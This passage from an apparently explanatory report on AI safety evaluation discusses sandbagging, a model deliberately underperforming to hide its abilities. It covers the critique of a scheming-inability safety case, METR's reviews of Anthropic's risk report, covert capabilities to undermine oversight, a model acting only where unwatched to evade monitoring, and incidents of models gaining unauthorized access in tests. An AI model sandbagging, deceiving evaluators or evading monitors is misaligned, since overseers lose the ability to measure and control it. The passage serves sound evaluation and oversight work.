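Later experiments support this defence only partly. Training improved the performance of both sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' final auditing game, but it recovers much less of a model's ability when the supervisor is very weak. If it recovered only a third of the ability in the example, the model would succeed on 10% of tasks instead of 30%, and the evaluator would need 29 failures in a row instead of nine. That is still a small test, so elicitation can be imperfect as long as it recovers a known share of the ability, but no number of tasks is enough if it might recover none.

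*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the strongest objection. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, including awareness of its own situation. The reviewers replied that if the model might have sandbagged, its results were only lower bounds on its ability. They found no argument in the safety case for ruling out sandbagging, no technique to counter it, and no analysis of how much the conclusion depended on it.

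They also considered the argument circular. A model needs some awareness of its situation to recognise a test and have a reason to fail it. If evaluators infer from its failures that it lacks this awareness, and then infer from the lack of awareness that the failures were genuine, they have assumed what they set out to show, and a larger test would not fix this.

The reviewers had other objections, also unrelated to the number of items. Each evaluation covered a single session, so it could not detect awareness that a model builds up through memory or over several sessions. The tests also measured the model's actions, such as whether it changed a configuration file, rather than directly measuring what it understands.

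Evaluators can test separately whether the model can sandbag, as the roadmap also suggests, but a capable model could deliberately do badly on that test too. Evidence that does not rely on the model's cooperation is more useful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) recommends comparing performance across contexts, adding noise to the model's weights, and forcing it to vary its answers so that a consistent pretence is harder to maintain. According to the paper, these measures cannot yet give complete assurance, and the problem is especially serious for tests of manipulation because deceiving the evaluators is itself a form of manipulation.

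The evaluation group METR used evidence of this kind when it assessed GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Neither is a set of scores that a sandbagging model could imitate, but the review depends on the written reasoning revealing the model's strategy, and the checklist depends on OpenAI's answers being accurate and complete.

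Given this objection, an inability argument cannot rest on scores alone. A small test can still support a useful claim if a model with the ability would succeed often and the evaluator has shown that the elicitation works on comparable sandbagging models. Even then, the claim covers only the methods tried, just as a pass in an adaptive audit covers only what that auditor would have found within the budget.

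### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* applies similar reasoning to a whole company's use of its models. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight methods. Several later claims depend on this one. Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment, which is good evidence that it is rare if the models cannot hide it, but much weaker evidence if they can.

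Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably have to act several times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 14. But a model that acts only where it knows nobody is watching could make all 14 attempts unnoticed, so the claim about covert capabilities has to rule this out.

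The report lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and may be aware of evaluations more often. It rates the overall risk from misalignment as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's assessment. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

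METR agreed with the conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it. It agreed largely because the models seemed incapable of sabotage, so it could be wrong if they are more capable than they appear. Everyday use would help reveal a model that hid its abilities in all its work, because the model would be less useful to Anthropic, but it would not reveal one that hid only the abilities relevant to sabotage.

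The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much more access to non-public data for its second review, the November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

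When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, it judged that a survey was too weak to support a claim of "very low" risk, partly because the sample was small. More responses could have strengthened the survey, but they would not have helped with the main doubt in the October review, which is whether Anthropic's methods would detect misalignment at all.

### What a report should state

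Kaur proposes a detailed template for reporting clean results and finds that current reports fall well short of it. Across nine documents from leading developers, only one result included exact numbers for both harmful outputs and trials. Six pieces of information are enough for a reader to judge which claim a clean result supports.

A report should give the number of independent items (n), the number of attempts at each, and the size of any groups of related items. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

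Readers need to know how the evaluator chose the items and searched the results, because an incomplete search can miss incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems during a test. It found three, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

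The larger scan is much better evidence, but its size does not show how reliably it detects incidents. Finding all four known cases supports only the claim that the scan detects more than 47% of incidents, and that assumes the cases are independent. They probably are not, because all four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner.

The evaluator should report every earlier run and say whether they fixed the number of items in advance. A developer might run 299 prompts, patch the particular failures it finds, and try again with 299 new ones. If the patches leave the overall harm rate at 1%, the chance of at least one clean result in five such runs is about 22%, compared with about 5% for a single run.

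An evaluator who wants to check the result after every item can use an e-process. To test whether the harm rate is at least 1%, a bettor can stake everything on each item being clean. Each clean item multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1/0.99, so it reaches the threshold of 20 after 299 clean items, the same number as in the fixed-length test. A single failure reduces the wealth to zero. A more cautious bettor, who expects a true rate of 0.2%, needs 373 clean items but can recover from a failure with about 200 more clean items.

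The report should state the highest rate the evaluator considers acceptable, the confidence level, and the number of attempts the claim covers. The evaluator should choose all three before seeing the results. For a task with several stages, the report should also state how much progress carries over after a failed attempt.

A description of elicitation effort includes the prompts, tools, number of attempts, and any training, along with the results of the same methods on a positive control. The claim that "the model failed after extensive elicitation" is hard to interpret without knowing whether that elicitation would have worked on a model that had the ability.

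An evaluation report should say why the evaluator assumes the model did its best, and how the conclusion would change if it did not. This assumption has to cover accidental concealment as well as strategic underperformance. Taylor and colleagues point out that developers can accidentally hide a model's abilities, for example when they try to make it forget dangerous knowledge but only suppress it. They add that training a model not to refuse requests could teach it to underperform quietly instead.

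A report that met these requirements might state that a model solved none of 299 tasks, with one attempt at each. The evaluator drew the tasks at random from a pool of 3,000 unrelated ones and fixed the number in advance. With 95% confidence, the model's success rate on such tasks is below 1% when it has the listed tools and has been trained on 200 worked solutions. The same training brought out the hidden ability in all five models built to sandbag, and the evaluator assumes that it would have brought out any hidden ability in this model.
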